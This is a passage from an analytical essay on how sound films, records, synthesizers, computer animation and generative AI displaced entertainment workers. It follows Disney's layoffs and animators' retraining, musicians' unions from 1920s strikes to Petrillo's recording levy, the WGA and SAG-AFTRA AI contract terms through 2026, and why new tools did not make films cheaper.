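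By March 2002 Disney had cut 500 animation jobs, announced that up to 265 more would go, and set aside $1 million to retrain traditional artists, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts*. The company still insisted that it would make both drawn and computer-animated films. But in April 2003 David Stainton, the new head of feature animation, told more than 525 employees that the studio would stop making drawn films for the foreseeable future, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Taipei Times (2005). Anyone interested in computer animation could join a six-month "CG boot camp".

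In January 2004 Disney closed its animation studio in Orlando, cutting about 258 jobs. It had already closed its studios in Paris and Tokyo. Disney was left with 600 animation staff, down 73 per cent from the 1999 peak, according to the Deseret News article *Disney animation studio in Orlando, Fla., is closing*. California's film and sound-recording employment fell by 17 per cent between 1999 and 2003, so a weak market in the state cannot explain most of Disney's job losses.

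It is harder to say whether computer animation caused this. Audiences preferred the computer-animated films of the time. Pixar's *The Incredibles* took $630 million in 2004, nearly as much as Disney's last eight animated films together. But in *Pen succumbs to power of pixel* (2005), the animation historian John Canemaker blames poor stories and executives who meddled in them. He points out that drawn films from abroad, such as *Spirited Away*, were among the most admired of the period. In 2001, a Disney animator had similarly complained that managers should be asking why audiences no longer loved the films.

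Pixar probably had better stories, and no comparison shows how much of its success came from them rather than from computer animation. Still, studio executives believed that audiences wanted computer animation, and this was enough to eliminate the drawing jobs. Disney closed its Orlando studio even though it had made *Lilo & Stitch*, one of the company's few recent successes, for much less than *Treasure Planet* had cost. Like the drum machine, computer animation displaced people mainly by making a new style fashionable.

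Disney announced in 2005 that it would close its last hand-drawn animation studio, in Australia. It later made a few more hand-drawn films, including *The Princess and the Frog*, but they did not lead to a lasting revival. In April 2013 it laid off most of its remaining hand-drawn animators, some of whom had worked there since *Beauty and the Beast*. According to *Disney Animation Lays Off Majority of 2D Animators* (Roy, 2013), Disney said it was not short of money and was keeping up with changing technology.

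### Who learned to use the computer?

The studios and the union ran large retraining programmes. AWN reports that the union used a federal grant to train 800 members in software for painting, three-dimensional animation and combining images, and that hundreds of the artists who took its classes later lost their jobs. DreamWorks retrained more of its hand-drawn film crew than any other studio. An animator there who had never used a computer might need more than ten weeks of classes, then a year or more of work before the tools felt natural.

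The move to computers was easier for artists whose skills carried over. Frank Gladstone, the head of artistic development at DreamWorks, said that background painters moved easily into lighting because they had always decided where light should fall. Some clean-up artists became animators after the computer removed a problem that had held them back, such as drawing too carefully. Effects animators, who drew flames and rain, had a much harder time because computer effects involved a lot of programming.

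Storyboards and character design still required drawing, so they attracted people who wanted to avoid the computer. Gladstone warned that switching to these jobs was no easier, since a great animator might be a poor story artist. He also admitted that some people had to change careers.

It is unknown how many of the 800 artists found work using their training, because nobody tracked them as the Bureau of Labor Statistics had tracked Washington's cinema musicians. Hulett, by then the guild's business representative, said that most were adapting, but he was talking about people still in the business. He estimated that 90 per cent of Disney's 1995 staff had left by 2004. The guild counted 1,400 staff in 1995, so about 140 of them would have remained, and more than three-quarters of the 600 people on staff in 2004 would have arrived after 1995. Not everyone who left had lost their job, since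 DreamWorks had hired some animators away with higher pay and others had reached retirement age.

After the Orlando closure, former employees went to California, Canada and India to find work, and some left their families behind, according to AWN. Others freelanced or gave up animation. A few founded studios, including one group that planned to keep drawing (VOA, *Disney Animators Form New Company*, 2004). Tom Bancroft, who worked in Orlando for more than ten years, told Kinchlow in *Former Disney Animator* (2026) that the closure had also destroyed the team's shared knowledge of "who was good at what," which the artists could not take with them individually.

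Animators who stayed in the business had less job security. In the 1990s studios had signed artists to long contracts and kept them between films. By 2009 only DreamWorks still did this, according to the Animation Guild. The others had copied visual-effects companies, hiring people for one production and laying them off when it ended. In 2013 even DreamWorks laid off more than 300 people. Disney hired many of them to finish *Frozen*, then made its own cuts when the film was done, as the guild's *2013* (2014) describes.

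Digital tools also increased the workload in some of the surviving jobs. By 2010 studios had come to expect more work in less time from designers and storyboard artists because they could draw directly on screens, according to the Animation Guild's *Who's Working in What Classifications* (2010). Storyboard artists could now assemble their drawings into a rough version of the film, and digital storyboards were starting to replace the work of timing directors, who decide how long each action lasts.

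### Effects artists follow the subsidies

The same computer skills were in demand in visual effects, a growing field that adds digital characters and scenery to live-action films. This gave some animators an alternative to cartoons. But like cartoon painting, effects work could be done almost anywhere, since a studio could send footage and receive the finished shots over a network.

Governments competed for these jobs with tax credits. Canada and the province of British Columbia, for example, refund part of the wages that effects companies pay to local artists. If the refund is 30 per cent, an artist who earns $100,000 costs the company $70,000. Film studios expect effects companies to pass on the saving, which pressures companies elsewhere to move or accept less money. The work moves even if artists in both places earn the same salary and use the same software.

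Los Angeles lost many effects jobs in this way. Rhythm & Hues, an effects company there with a long-established training programme, filed for bankruptcy in February 2013, the same month its work on *Life of Pi* won an Academy Award. Subsidies were only one of its problems, since effects companies also bid fixed prices for work that directors kept changing. In 2014 Sony Pictures Imageworks announced that it would move its headquarters from the Los Angeles area to Vancouver. Artists could often stay in the occupation by moving to another country, but that is hard for someone with a family and a mortgage.

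It is hard to say how many jobs visual effects added in the United States. Most effects companies had no union, so the guild's figures leave out their employees. Federal statistics group effects artists and animators into one occupation, which also includes people who make video games and advertisements. That total could rise because of games even while film work was moving abroad.

### Did animation end up with more jobs?

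The guild's figures are the best long-running employment data for Los Angeles. Some count active members and others count people working at union studios, which gives a lower number because some members are always between jobs.

| Year | Active members | Working at union studios |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier 1980s | 1,000–1,600 | |
| 1987 | 800 | |
| 1989 | 700 | |
| Mid-1990s | About 2,900 | |
| 2009 | 2,945 | 2,545 |
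| 2013 | | 2,924 |
| 2016 | | 3,794 |
| 2023 | About 6,000 | |

Membership in 2009 was about the same as at the height of the drawn-film boom, although hand drawing had fallen from 90 per cent of the work to about a third. New union jobs had fully replaced those lost, though they did not always go to the same people. In 1988–89 a quarter of members, about 175 people, worked in ink and paint. By 2009 that category had gone, and the largest listed in the Animation Guild's (2009) breakdown was technical directors, who do jobs such as rigging characters and setting up simulations of hair or water. There were 587 of them, compared with 484 animators and assistant animators.

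The 2023 membership figure of 6,000 exaggerates the later growth in jobs. Nearly 1,000 people had gained the right to join since December 2021, when their studios were newly organised, and at least 668 were production workers such as coordinators and managers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood’s animation workers are unionizing at a rapid pace. Here’s why* (2023). Most of the nearly 1,000 already had jobs in animation. Without them, membership would have been about 5,000. In 2010, 87 per cent of active members were working. If the same was true in 2016, the guild had about 4,400 active members then, so membership outside the newly organised studios grew by perhaps 15 per cent by 2023. Layoffs followed, and the guild later estimated that at least a third of its members had lost a job within a year, according to TheWrap's *Animation Anger*.

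Television accounts for much of the growth after 2009. *Current Studio Employment* (Hulett, 2016) lists about 3,600 people at the larger union studios. Sorting the studios by main product puts about 1,350 of these people in cinema features and most of the rest in television. Computer animation therefore can't be credited with all the new jobs, because cable channels such as Nickelodeon and Cartoon Network wanted more series and would have needed writers and storyboard artists whichever technique they used.

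Computer-animated features still needed large crews. Around 2004 Gladstone thought 50 or 60 people might be able to make an animated feature. In 2016 DreamWorks employed 584 people at its feature studio and Disney employed 570. These studios had several films in progress at once, and a small team could make a simpler film. But the big studios kept using better software to make more complicated pictures, as Disney had with CAPS.

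Animators as a group did well for about thirty years after 1989, if "animator" includes the people who build and light digital characters, but those whose skill was inking cels or cleaning up drawings did badly. Employment figures taken every few years don't show this difference, because a new technical director in 2005 offsets a clean-up artist who left in 2002.

Los Angeles gained animation jobs but lost its near-monopoly on the work. Television studios there kept the writing and design, while most of the animating stayed abroad. Pixar grew up near San Francisco without a union, so its jobs do not appear in the guild's figures. Other pioneers of computer-animated features worked in Texas, Illinois, New York and Hawaii. The guild's growth therefore understates the number of new American jobs, and it does not reflect the effects work that moved to Canada.

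Women's share of the work probably did not grow, and it may have fallen. According to the Animation Guild (2016), slightly more than 23 per cent of people working under guild contracts in 2016 were women, or about 880 people. If nearly all the ink-and-paint workers of 1988–89 were women, they alone made up almost as large a share of the union, without counting women who drew or wrote. Many more women worked in Los Angeles animation in 2016 than in 1989, and in better jobs than tracing. But most of the new jobs had gone to men, and the ink-and-paint department, which had employed mostly women, had disappeared.

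## What did unions try, and what did it achieve?

Los Angeles animators won a guarantee of local work in their 1979 strike and lost it in their 1982 strike. Musicians' unions had been trying to protect jobs from machines since sound films arrived. They went on strike, picketed, ran advertisements, refused to make records and told employers how many players to hire.

Musicians' first strikes went surprisingly well. In 1927 those in St. Louis struck over sound films and won seven weeks of full pay without playing, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the AFM's New York branch, Local 802. Some theatres elsewhere paid orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. But strikes in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle and Chicago in 1928 did not stop the dismissals, because cinemas with sound equipment did not need musicians. By 1931 Joseph Weber, the AFM's president,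 admitted that his members could not close a single theatre by refusing to work, according to Leiter's history of the union, *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953).

### Asking audiences to object

Weber believed that the union could not block a new technology for long, but that the public might reject it. Several branches, led by St. Louis, wanted members to stop recording film scores, but Weber feared that studios would offer good players annual salaries to leave the union. The AFM's 1928 and 1929 conventions sided with him and authorised a publicity campaign.

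The union began advertising in earnest late in 1929 and bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. One advertisement showed an iron man ripping the strings out of a harp while a dog howled and an angel cried. The union argued that "canned music" debased the art, and avoided presenting the dispute as workers against machines. Early in 1930 it founded the Music Defense League, which people joined by sending in a newspaper coupon, and more than three million coupons arrived. Popular accounts put the cost of the campaign at about $500,000, but Leiter, who read every issue of the union's newspaper, puts it at nearly $1 million over two years.

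Even the higher figure was a reasonable amount to risk. Theatre musicians' combined pay fell from almost $1 million a week in 1929 to less than $700,000 in 1930, so the campaign cost about as much as three or four weeks of the lost wages. But the coupons committed nobody to anything, and cinema owners could save money by dismissing their musicians. An orchestra of 15 players at $60 a week each cost $900 a week, or $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000, which an owner could recover in about 17 weeks without the orchestra. To save those players' jobs, the League's supporters would have had to stay at home in sufficient numbers to reduce the cinema's income by $900 a week. Instead, national attendance rose from 50 million a week in 1926 to 90 million in 1930.

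Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the dismissals a little and kept the public interested in live music. As evidence of that interest, he cites a New York newspaper that questioned six people, five of whom wanted the orchestras back. Six people are too few to represent the public, and people who prefer an orchestra may still go to a cinema without one.

The union also organised Living Music Day, when shops in more than 120 cities held concerts and advertised them in the local newspaper. Its branches supplied the bands for free, hoping that paid work would follow. Very few branches repeated the experiment.

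By 1936 Local 802 had lost patience with publicity. Nearly 5,000 people met at the Manhattan Opera House to start a campaign for the return of live performers, or "flesh", to New York's cinemas. The branch proposed a boycott, printed 50,000 buttons and picketed cinemas across the city. It then concentrated on the RKO chain's 28 cinemas there, and 200 members held a sit-in at the RKO Palace. The AFM's 1937 convention refused to support the campaign, and in July the branch gave up because it could not afford to continue. It had won no lasting jobs. In 1950 the United States had 9,635 cinemas with at least 500 seats, but only 458 cinemas employed any musicians, and only 57 of those did so year-round.

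### Refusing to make records

James Petrillo, who led the AFM's Chicago branch and became the union's president in 1940, thought musicians who made records were helping to create their own replacements, unlike most workers who lose their jobs to machines. He concluded that they were entitled to stop. His Chicago members refused to record for 18 months in 1937 and 1938 and lost a quarter of a million dollars in wages. On 1 August 1942 he extended the ban to the whole union.

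The ban hardly hurt the record companies at first. They had stockpiled recordings, and the war had cut off their supply of shellac, so they could not have pressed many more discs anyway. They also recorded singers with vocal groups imitating the missing band, until Petrillo persuaded the leading singers to stop. In a Gallup poll that summer, 73 per cent of people wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo, and 12 per cent were opposed. The Justice Department asked a court to end the ban as an illegal restraint of trade, but the judge refused, ruling that it was a labour dispute. The Supreme Court upheld the decision.

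In February 1943 the union demanded that record companies pay a fee on every record into a fund for unemployed musicians. A Local 802 committee had proposed something similar in 1929, including royalties on sound films. The companies objected to paying musicians they had never employed. Decca gave in that September, and the other companies gradually followed, except for Columbia, RCA Victor and a division of the broadcaster NBC that made recordings for radio.

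In June 1944 the National War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work and told the companies to negotiate payments to a fund. Petrillo refused, and in October he also turned down a personal request from President Roosevelt. By then shellac was easier to get and Decca was recording almost all the new songs. The violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had long recorded only for RCA Victor, made a deal with Decca, and other stars seemed likely to leave too. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in that November, more than 27 months into the strike.

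The companies agreed to pay from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a $2 record, or between 0.7 and 2.5 per cent of the price. They paid more than $4.5 million into the fund for the years up to the end of 1947. The union spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1950 on nearly 19,000 free performances at veterans' hospitals, schools and other institutions. These provided about 450,000 single engagements, at roughly $10 each.

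### Why did the levy restore no theatre jobs?

Musicians would not have had the fund without the ban, but it was small compared with what they had lost. The table uses Leiter's figures, without adjusting for inflation.

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Theatre musicians' pay, 1929 | About $50 million |
| Theatre musicians' pay, 1950 | $7.1 million |
| Radio stations' staff musicians' pay, 1949 | $10.75 million |
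| Recording fund's spending, 1947–50 | About $1.5 million |

Radio staff musicians earned about $4,400 on average in 1949. At that rate, the fund could have supported about 340 people full time, while some 10,000 union members had lost theatre jobs by mid-1931.

A larger fund would not have brought back the orchestras either, because the levy did not make sound films more expensive for cinemas to show. It applied to records and to recordings made for radio. To make a 15-piece orchestra competitive, a levy would have had to add about $900 a week to the cost of using a recorded score.

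Radio stations escaped almost as completely, though Petrillo had wanted above all to make them hire more musicians. Record prices did not rise, so stations paid no more. A rise would have cost them little anyway, because they bought only 1 per cent of all records and could play each disc many times. Home listeners bought about 80 per cent and juke-box operators 19 per cent.

The union divided the money among its branches according to how many members they had, not how much work those members had lost. The first allocation gave most branches $10.43 per member, about a quarter of what a player earned for a three-hour recording session. An organist who had lost a full-time cinema job counted the same as a member who played at weddings. Branches then chose which members to hire, and some members complained of favouritism. The fund helped musicians as a group but did little for those who had lost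 most.

A levy can also drive work away, as another of the union's levies did when television producers took their recording abroad in the 1950s.

### Congress takes Petrillo's weapons away

Petrillo also gave each radio station a quota of musicians to hire. If a station refused, he could stop bands from playing for its whole network. He charged standby fees too, so a station that broadcast an amateur or military band might have to pay union musicians who did not play. Staff musicians earned $10.75 million in 1949, about seven times the recording fund's annual spending. Stations would have hired some musicians without pressure, so the quotas account for only part of that sum.

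These rules made Petrillo powerful enemies. In July 1942 he ordered NBC to cancel concerts by about 160 young musicians at the National Music Camp in Interlochen, Michigan. NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra, without hiring anyone. During the war, musicians also struck for 11 months at KSTP, a radio station in St. Paul, Minnesota. They won some jobs but infuriated many members of Congress.

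In April 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, to pay for work nobody did, or to pay extra for using records. Petrillo challenged it by calling a strike at a Chicago station that had refused to double its staff of three musicians. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1947. A judge later acquitted Petrillo because the government had not proved that he coerced the station. The union stopped collecting standby fees from radio, and over the next few years the number of staff musicians fell substantially. Television was taking over from radio at the same time, so the law may not have been the main cause.

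The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 also threatened the recording fund by requiring unions and employers to control welfare funds jointly and to spend them only on employees of the companies that paid in. The recording contracts expired at the end of that year, and on 1 January 1948 Petrillo stopped all recording again. This time the big companies had stockpiled enough music for several years, though they still needed new songs. Imports and bootleg recordings also increased.

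The two sides settled in December 1948. The companies agreed to keep paying between 1 and 2.5 per cent of the retail price of each record, but the money would go to an independent trustee whom the companies appointed. The trustee would spend it on free live concerts and could hire musicians who did not belong to the union. Recording wages stayed the same. The union had saved the levy by halting recording for nearly a year, but it no longer controlled the money.

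### Synthesizers in London and New York

In 1982, after Barry Manilow's tour, the Central London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted for a ban on synthesizers. The national union never adopted the ban as policy, though popular accounts say it did, and British musicians went on using synthesizers freely.

A national ban on synthesizers would have been much harder to maintain than Petrillo's recording ban. His members could all agree that a record might replace them, and those who played on records could earn a living elsewhere while the ban lasted. By 1982 many British musicians played the synthesizer as their main instrument, so a ban would have protected violinists' work by taking work from keyboard players.

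Broadway musicians had a more practical defence in their contract, which set a minimum number of players for each theatre. In 2003 producers wanted to abolish the minimums and prepared computerised "virtual orchestras" to keep their musicals running through a strike. The musicians walked out on 7 March. The virtual orchestras could not keep the shows open without actors and stagehands, who refused to cross the picket lines, and nearly every Broadway musical closed for four days.

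The settlement kept the minimums but cut them in the largest theatres from between 24 and 26 players to 18 or 19, with a promise not to reduce them further for ten years. The musicians therefore kept about three-quarters of the guaranteed jobs in those theatres. Unlike the recording fund, the minimums paid people to do the work that machines threatened. Producers objected that they might have to pay players whom a show did not need, the same objection that had led to the Lea Act. The minimums did not help musicians outside Broadway, where a producer could use a synthesizer or close the show.

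### What writers and actors have won on AI

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, won its first AI rules in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Writers feared that studios would generate scripts with AI and hire people only to revise them, which pays much less than writing an original, according to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023). Mike Schur, a member of the guild's negotiating committee, thought studios might decide before the next negotiations, in 2026, that they did not need writers at all. Studios still needed writers when the guild's members approved a new contract in April 2026.

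Writers feared that studios would save money by generating screenplays with AI and paying writers only to rewrite them. The 2023 contract removed that saving. A studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must pay them as its first writer, as the WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains. The studio must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. It can't require writers to use AI, but they may choose to if the studio agrees.

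Actors won different terms in 2023, because AI can copy a particular person's face or voice. According to SAG-AFTRA (2023), the actors' union, producers need an actor's consent to make and use a digital replica, and they must pay for it. They also need consent if they prompt an AI model with an actor's name and features and the resulting face has a recognisable feature, such as the actor's nose.

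The actors' 2026 contract closes several gaps in these rules, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers must now pay an actor who supplies a ready-made replica at least the rate for a day's acting, plus residuals if a live actor would have earned them. The 2023 contract let producers use replicas to dub actors into other languages without their consent, but producers will need it for films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027.

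Consent protects the actor a producer wants to copy, but not the people who would otherwise have got the work. If a Hollywood star agrees to let a replica of her speak French, the French actor who used to dub her films has no say under this contract.

### The "Tilly tax"

Synthetic performers, which look human but do not depict any identifiable person, are a greater threat to actors' jobs because there is nobody to ask for consent. The best-known is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". The A.V. Club reported that, before the 2026 negotiations, the actors' union wanted to make synthetic performers cost as much to use as real actors. The union had already made some progress towards this in its 2025 contract for commercials.

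That contract bars producers from using synthetic performers mainly to save money. A producer who breaks the rule must pay the union's benefit funds whatever a human would have earned. If a commercial shows both a synthetic performer and at least one human, the producer must pay the funds 1.5 times the fee for a day's session, plus benefit contributions and any fees for showing the commercial, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). If no human appears on camera, the producer and the union must negotiate the amount.

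This payment is the closest successor to Petrillo's levy, but it is far higher. The record companies paid at most 2.5 per cent of a record's price, however many musicians the record might replace. The payment for a synthetic performer depends on an actor's pay and can exceed the union minimum. On similar terms, a cinema in 1930 would have paid $1,350 a week to replace an orchestra that cost $900. Some producers might still choose a synthetic performer to avoid travel or a long shoot, but they would save nothing on minimum fees.

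The money supports benefit plans rather than going to the actor who missed the job. Actors have to meet an eligibility threshold to qualify for the union's health plan, so those who lose the most work could lose their coverage while the plan collects money for the use of their replacements.

The film and television studios refused a "Tilly tax". Two studio sources told TheWrap, for *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, that the studios refused because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios instead agreed that they do not intend to give a synthetic performer a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". A producer must notify the union, negotiate with it, and show that the synthetic performer would add more than a replica of a real actor could. If the producer breaks these rules, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay.

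The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this uncertainty will deter producers, who must also allow about a month for the process. That seems plausible while synthetic performers save producers little money. If one could save a studio millions of dollars, the studio might accept a month's delay and the risk of an uncertain penalty.

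### How do the AI terms compare with earlier ones?

Most of the AI terms resemble something that an entertainment union had tried before.

| AI term | Earlier counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full writing fee for reworking an AI script | Standby fees for radio musicians | The writer does the work |
| Pay for a digital replica | Pay for musicians when stations rebroadcast their recordings | The actor can refuse, and a replica can give new performances |
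| Payments for synthetic performers in commercials | Levy on records | The amount depends on an actor's pay |
| Rules on synthetic performers in films and television | Broadway minimums | No fixed number of jobs |
| Notice when studios license work to train AI | Levy on records | No guaranteed payment |

Under the 2026 contract, producers can't use replicas during a strike if the actor could have refused the work and the use requires consent. This ban has no direct counterpart, but the recording bans show why it matters. Petrillo's members could stop making records, but companies could still sell the ones already made. Replicas would be more useful to a studio than a stockpile of recordings because they can perform new scripts.

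Writers also have staffing rules closer to Broadway's. On some programmes, studios must keep two writers employed during production besides the person in charge of the series. The WGA (2026) reports that its new contract extends this rule to more pay-television and streaming programmes. Such rules protect a number of jobs whether or not the studio uses AI.

The unions have won least on AI training, although Petrillo's argument fits it best. A model trained on scripts and performances may compete with the people who made them, as records competed with musicians. Under their 2026 contracts, writers and actors receive notice if a studio licenses their work to train certain commercial AI systems, and their unions can ask to discuss payment, but the studio does not have to pay. The contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, not AI developers that use the work without a licence. The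 unions have therefore turned to the courts. In October 2026 the AFM joined the writers', actors' and directors' unions in supporting the *New York Times* in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

Animators and musicians have also negotiated AI terms. The Animation Guild's 2024 contract gives artists notice and a right to consultation when a studio wants them to use generative AI, but no general right to refuse. Some members of the guild's negotiating committee opposed the contract as too weak. It protects artists much less than the guild's 1979 guarantee of local work did. Actors who voice television cartoons have separate contracts, which they renewed in October 2026 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

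The AFM's 2024 agreement with the film studios gave musicians AI protections and the streaming residuals they had lacked. Singers won the right to consent and be paid when record companies release recordings that use digital replicas of their voices. For most players, the streaming residuals are probably worth more at first than the AI protections. An orchestral violinist has no recognisable sound to license, and a studio that wants generic strings doesn't need to copy any particular player.

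### Did resistance fail?

One reading of this history is that resistance to new technology failed. The best evidence for this is the theatre musicians, who tried strikes, advertisements and pickets over a decade, but cinemas still dismissed nearly all of them. The recording bans did not stop the spread of records, and the London branch's motion did not slow the synthesizer. Resistance could also backfire. Petrillo's campaign against amateur broadcasts created hardly any work and helped to bring about a law that weakened his union.

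But this judges the unions by whether they stopped a machine, which was often not their aim. Petrillo was willing to end his first ban in return for a levy, and he got one. Broadway musicians kept most of their guaranteed jobs, and actors are now paid for replicas that a studio might otherwise have used for free. Delay also helped, since contracts gave some of Washington's cinema musicians about two more years of wages before most of them entered a terrible job market.

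Unions did secure a share of the gains in several cases, but the share was sometimes tiny. The record levy raised enough money for a few hundred full-time jobs at most, and the animators' guarantee of local work lasted three years. Unions were also better at winning money for their members in general than at helping workers displaced by machines.

A union's success depended more on whether the employer still needed the people refusing to work than on how militant the union was. Petrillo was as stubborn in 1948 as in 1942 but won less. Record companies needed musicians for new songs, and Broadway producers needed the actors who supported the musicians' strike. Cinemas with sound equipment needed no musicians, and television studios in 1982 could send their animation to Asia. The law also mattered, because the courts protected the first recording ban and Congress then restricted what the union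 could do with its power.

Writers and actors negotiated their AI terms while studios still needed them for almost every production. Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining the "fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but American writers and actors did have enforceable rules by the end of 2023. Those rules may be harder to defend later. If synthetic performers become good enough to play leading roles, actors could end up like Weber's musicians in 1931, unable to shut anything down by striking.

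The contracts run until 2030. The studios proposed four years instead of the usual three for the sake of stability, and the actors' union agreed after the studios improved their offer, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). More than 91 per cent of the actors who voted approved the deal, but only about 19 per cent of those eligible voted, according to Dalton's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). The longer contract protects the gains of 2026 for an extra year, but it also delays the actors' next chance to strike for stronger terms, and AI could greatly reduce their bargaining power in the meantime.

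## Did new tools make productions cheaper?

Employers fought many union rules because they expected machines to save them money. Machines usually did make particular tasks cheaper, but that did not necessarily make the finished film or record cheaper, because its makers could spend the savings on something else.

Suppose lighting takes 10 per cent of an animated film's budget, and new software cuts the cost of placing each light by 90 per cent. If the artists use as many lights as before, the film becomes 9 per cent cheaper. If they use ten times as many, it costs exactly what it did before, and with twenty times as many it costs 10 per cent more. As a formula:

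new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − s + s × (1 − r) × m

Here s is the task's share of the budget, r is the fraction by which the tool cuts the cost of each unit of the task, and m is the amount of the task the makers now use divided by the amount they used before. The saving cannot exceed s, and it disappears once m reaches 1/(1 − r).

### Sound saved money in cinemas and cost money in studios

Sound let cinemas dismiss their musicians, but studios had to pay for soundstages, engineers and recorded scores. The federal census of manufactures recorded the total cost of film production every two years, and *The motion picture industry* (1935) lists the number of American features released. Dividing the total cost by the number of features gives a rough cost per feature. Constant-dollar figures here and below use the American consumer price index.

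| Year | Production costs | American features | Cost per feature | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | $134.3 million | 668 | $201,000 | $3.6 million |
| 1929 | $184.1 million | 705 | $261,000 | $4.8 million |
| 1931 | $154.4 million | 505 | $306,000 | $6.3 million |
| 1933 | $119.3 million | 507 | $235,000 | $5.7 million |

The totals include short films and newsreels, so they overstate what a feature cost. Costs also varied widely around the averages. *The art of sound pictures* (1930) put formulaic westerns and slapstick at $40,000 to $60,000, including selling costs, and most fairly good pictures at $125,000 to $250,000, while many cost over $500,000.

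Part of the rise between 1927 and 1929 was spending on new equipment that studios would not have to buy every year. According to *Boom to Bust*, the Wall Street Journal argued in 1930 that sound films cost no more to make than silent ones, and often less. Dialogue forced studios to plan more carefully, so they cut fewer expensive scenes after shooting them, and they spent less time on location. At first, studios also filmed each scene with several cameras at once, a wasteful practice they dropped in about 1930.

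Yet the cost per feature was even higher in 1931. Studios were making fewer films by then, so each film accounted for a larger share of their fixed costs. By 1933, even after deep budget cuts, a feature cost 17 per cent more than in 1927 in nominal dollars. Because other prices had fallen sharply, the increase was 57 per cent in constant dollars. Sound probably made features more expensive, though these figures are too rough to show by how much.

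Studios could afford this because sound sold tickets. *Boom to Bust* reports that film companies' profits rose by 160 per cent in 1929. In 1931 the studios spent $20 million more than in 1927, the same amount that Weber estimated musicians had lost in yearly income. The Depression affected both numbers, but they suggest that the industry as a whole may have saved very little on music and production combined.

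### Did the photocopier halve the cost of a cartoon?

Disney's photocopier is the best-known example of a machine that made films cheaper. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the cost of *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* at $4 million and says that photocopying cut costs in half. But *Sleeping Beauty* had cost $6 million two years earlier, so the cost fell by only a third, or 35 per cent after inflation.

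| Film | Budget at the time | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice in Wonderland*, *Peter Pan*, *Lady and the Tramp* (1951–55) | About $3 million each | $35–36 million each |
| *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) | $6 million | $65 million |
| *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961) | $4 million | $42 million |
| *Toy Story* (1995) | $30 million | $62 million |
| *Ralph Breaks the Internet* (2018) | $175 million | $219 million |

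*Sleeping Beauty* is a poor baseline because it was unusually lavish. Its detailed widescreen backgrounds helped make it twice as expensive as Disney's earlier features of the 1950s, according to the Walt Disney Family Museum. *Dalmatians* cost about a fifth more in constant dollars than those earlier films, which Disney's inkers had traced by hand.

Disney also cut costs on *Dalmatians* in other ways, so some of the saving did not come from the photocopier. Bill Peet wrote the story almost alone, whereas earlier features had used dozens of story artists, and the background painters filled in flat areas of colour instead of rendering details such as doorknobs.

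Chuck Jones, who directed cartoons for Warner Bros., was more careful, and thought *Dalmatians* cost about half of what it would have cost to animate all those spotted dogs by hand. This is plausible, because the photocopier saved animators' time as well as inkers'. The animation historian Charles Solomon told Smithsonian magazine that an animator could draw two to four puppies, copy them, and stagger their movements to fill a scene. But Disney probably wouldn't have chosen a film with 101 spotted dogs if inkers had needed to trace every spot. The photocopier made an otherwise extravagant film affordable, but that doesn't mean it made ordinary films cheap.

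Smithsonian magazine reports that CAPS, Disney's later computer system, saved the animation department more money. CAPS may have made each drawing cheaper to colour, but Disney's films still cost about as much as before.

### Why faster computers did not shorten the wait

*Toy Story* made computer animation look cheap. The film cost $30 million, according to Wikipedia's *Toy Story*. It employed 110 people, compared with 800 for *The Lion King* a year earlier, according to a fan site, Facts and Figment's *Reach for the Sky! Five(ish) Fun Facts About Toy Story*, though the two figures may not count the same kinds of worker. The Spokesman-Review reports that only 27 of the people on *Toy Story* were animators.

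Later computer-animated films cost far more than *Toy Story*. Press reports put *Cars 2* (2011) and *Monsters University* (2013) at about $200 million each, more than four times as much in constant dollars. *'Sleeping Beauty' At 60* (2019) compares *Sleeping Beauty*, which nearly ended Disney's feature animation and cost $52 million in 2019 money, with *Ralph Breaks the Internet*, which reportedly cost $175 million. In sixty years, computers took over inking, painting, photography and most of the drawing, but the cost of a Disney feature more than tripled.

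Computing itself had become vastly cheaper, but Pixar used much more of it to render each frame.

| Film | Computers | Rendering time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| *Toy Story* (1995) | 117 workstations | 7 hours |
| *Cars 2* (2011) | 12,500 processor cores | 11.5 hours |
| *Monsters University* (2013) | About 20,000 processors | 29 hours |
| *Coco* (2017) | | 50 hours budgeted, sometimes 150 |

The *Toy Story* average is 800,000 machine-hours divided by 114,240 frames, both figures reported by The Spokesman-Review. Individual frames took from three hours to a full day, according to SFO Museum's *Toy Story at Twenty*. The computer counts for the first two films are from *Toy Story Story* and Gizmodo's *12,500 CPU Cores Were Required to Render Cars 2*, and the count for *Monsters University* is from Fortune (2015).

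Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, had noticed long before that rendering time stays constant as technology advances, because artists use faster computers to make more complicated pictures. This pattern is known as Blinn's law, but at Pixar rendering time rose. The table understates the increase in computing per frame because it measures how long each frame took, not how many processors worked on it. Sanjay Bakshi, who supervised the technical work on *Monsters University*, calculated that the film used 100 million processor-hours. That is about 670 for each of its roughly 150,000 frames, so more than twenty processors must have worked on each frame at once, and each processor was far faster than the machines of 1995.

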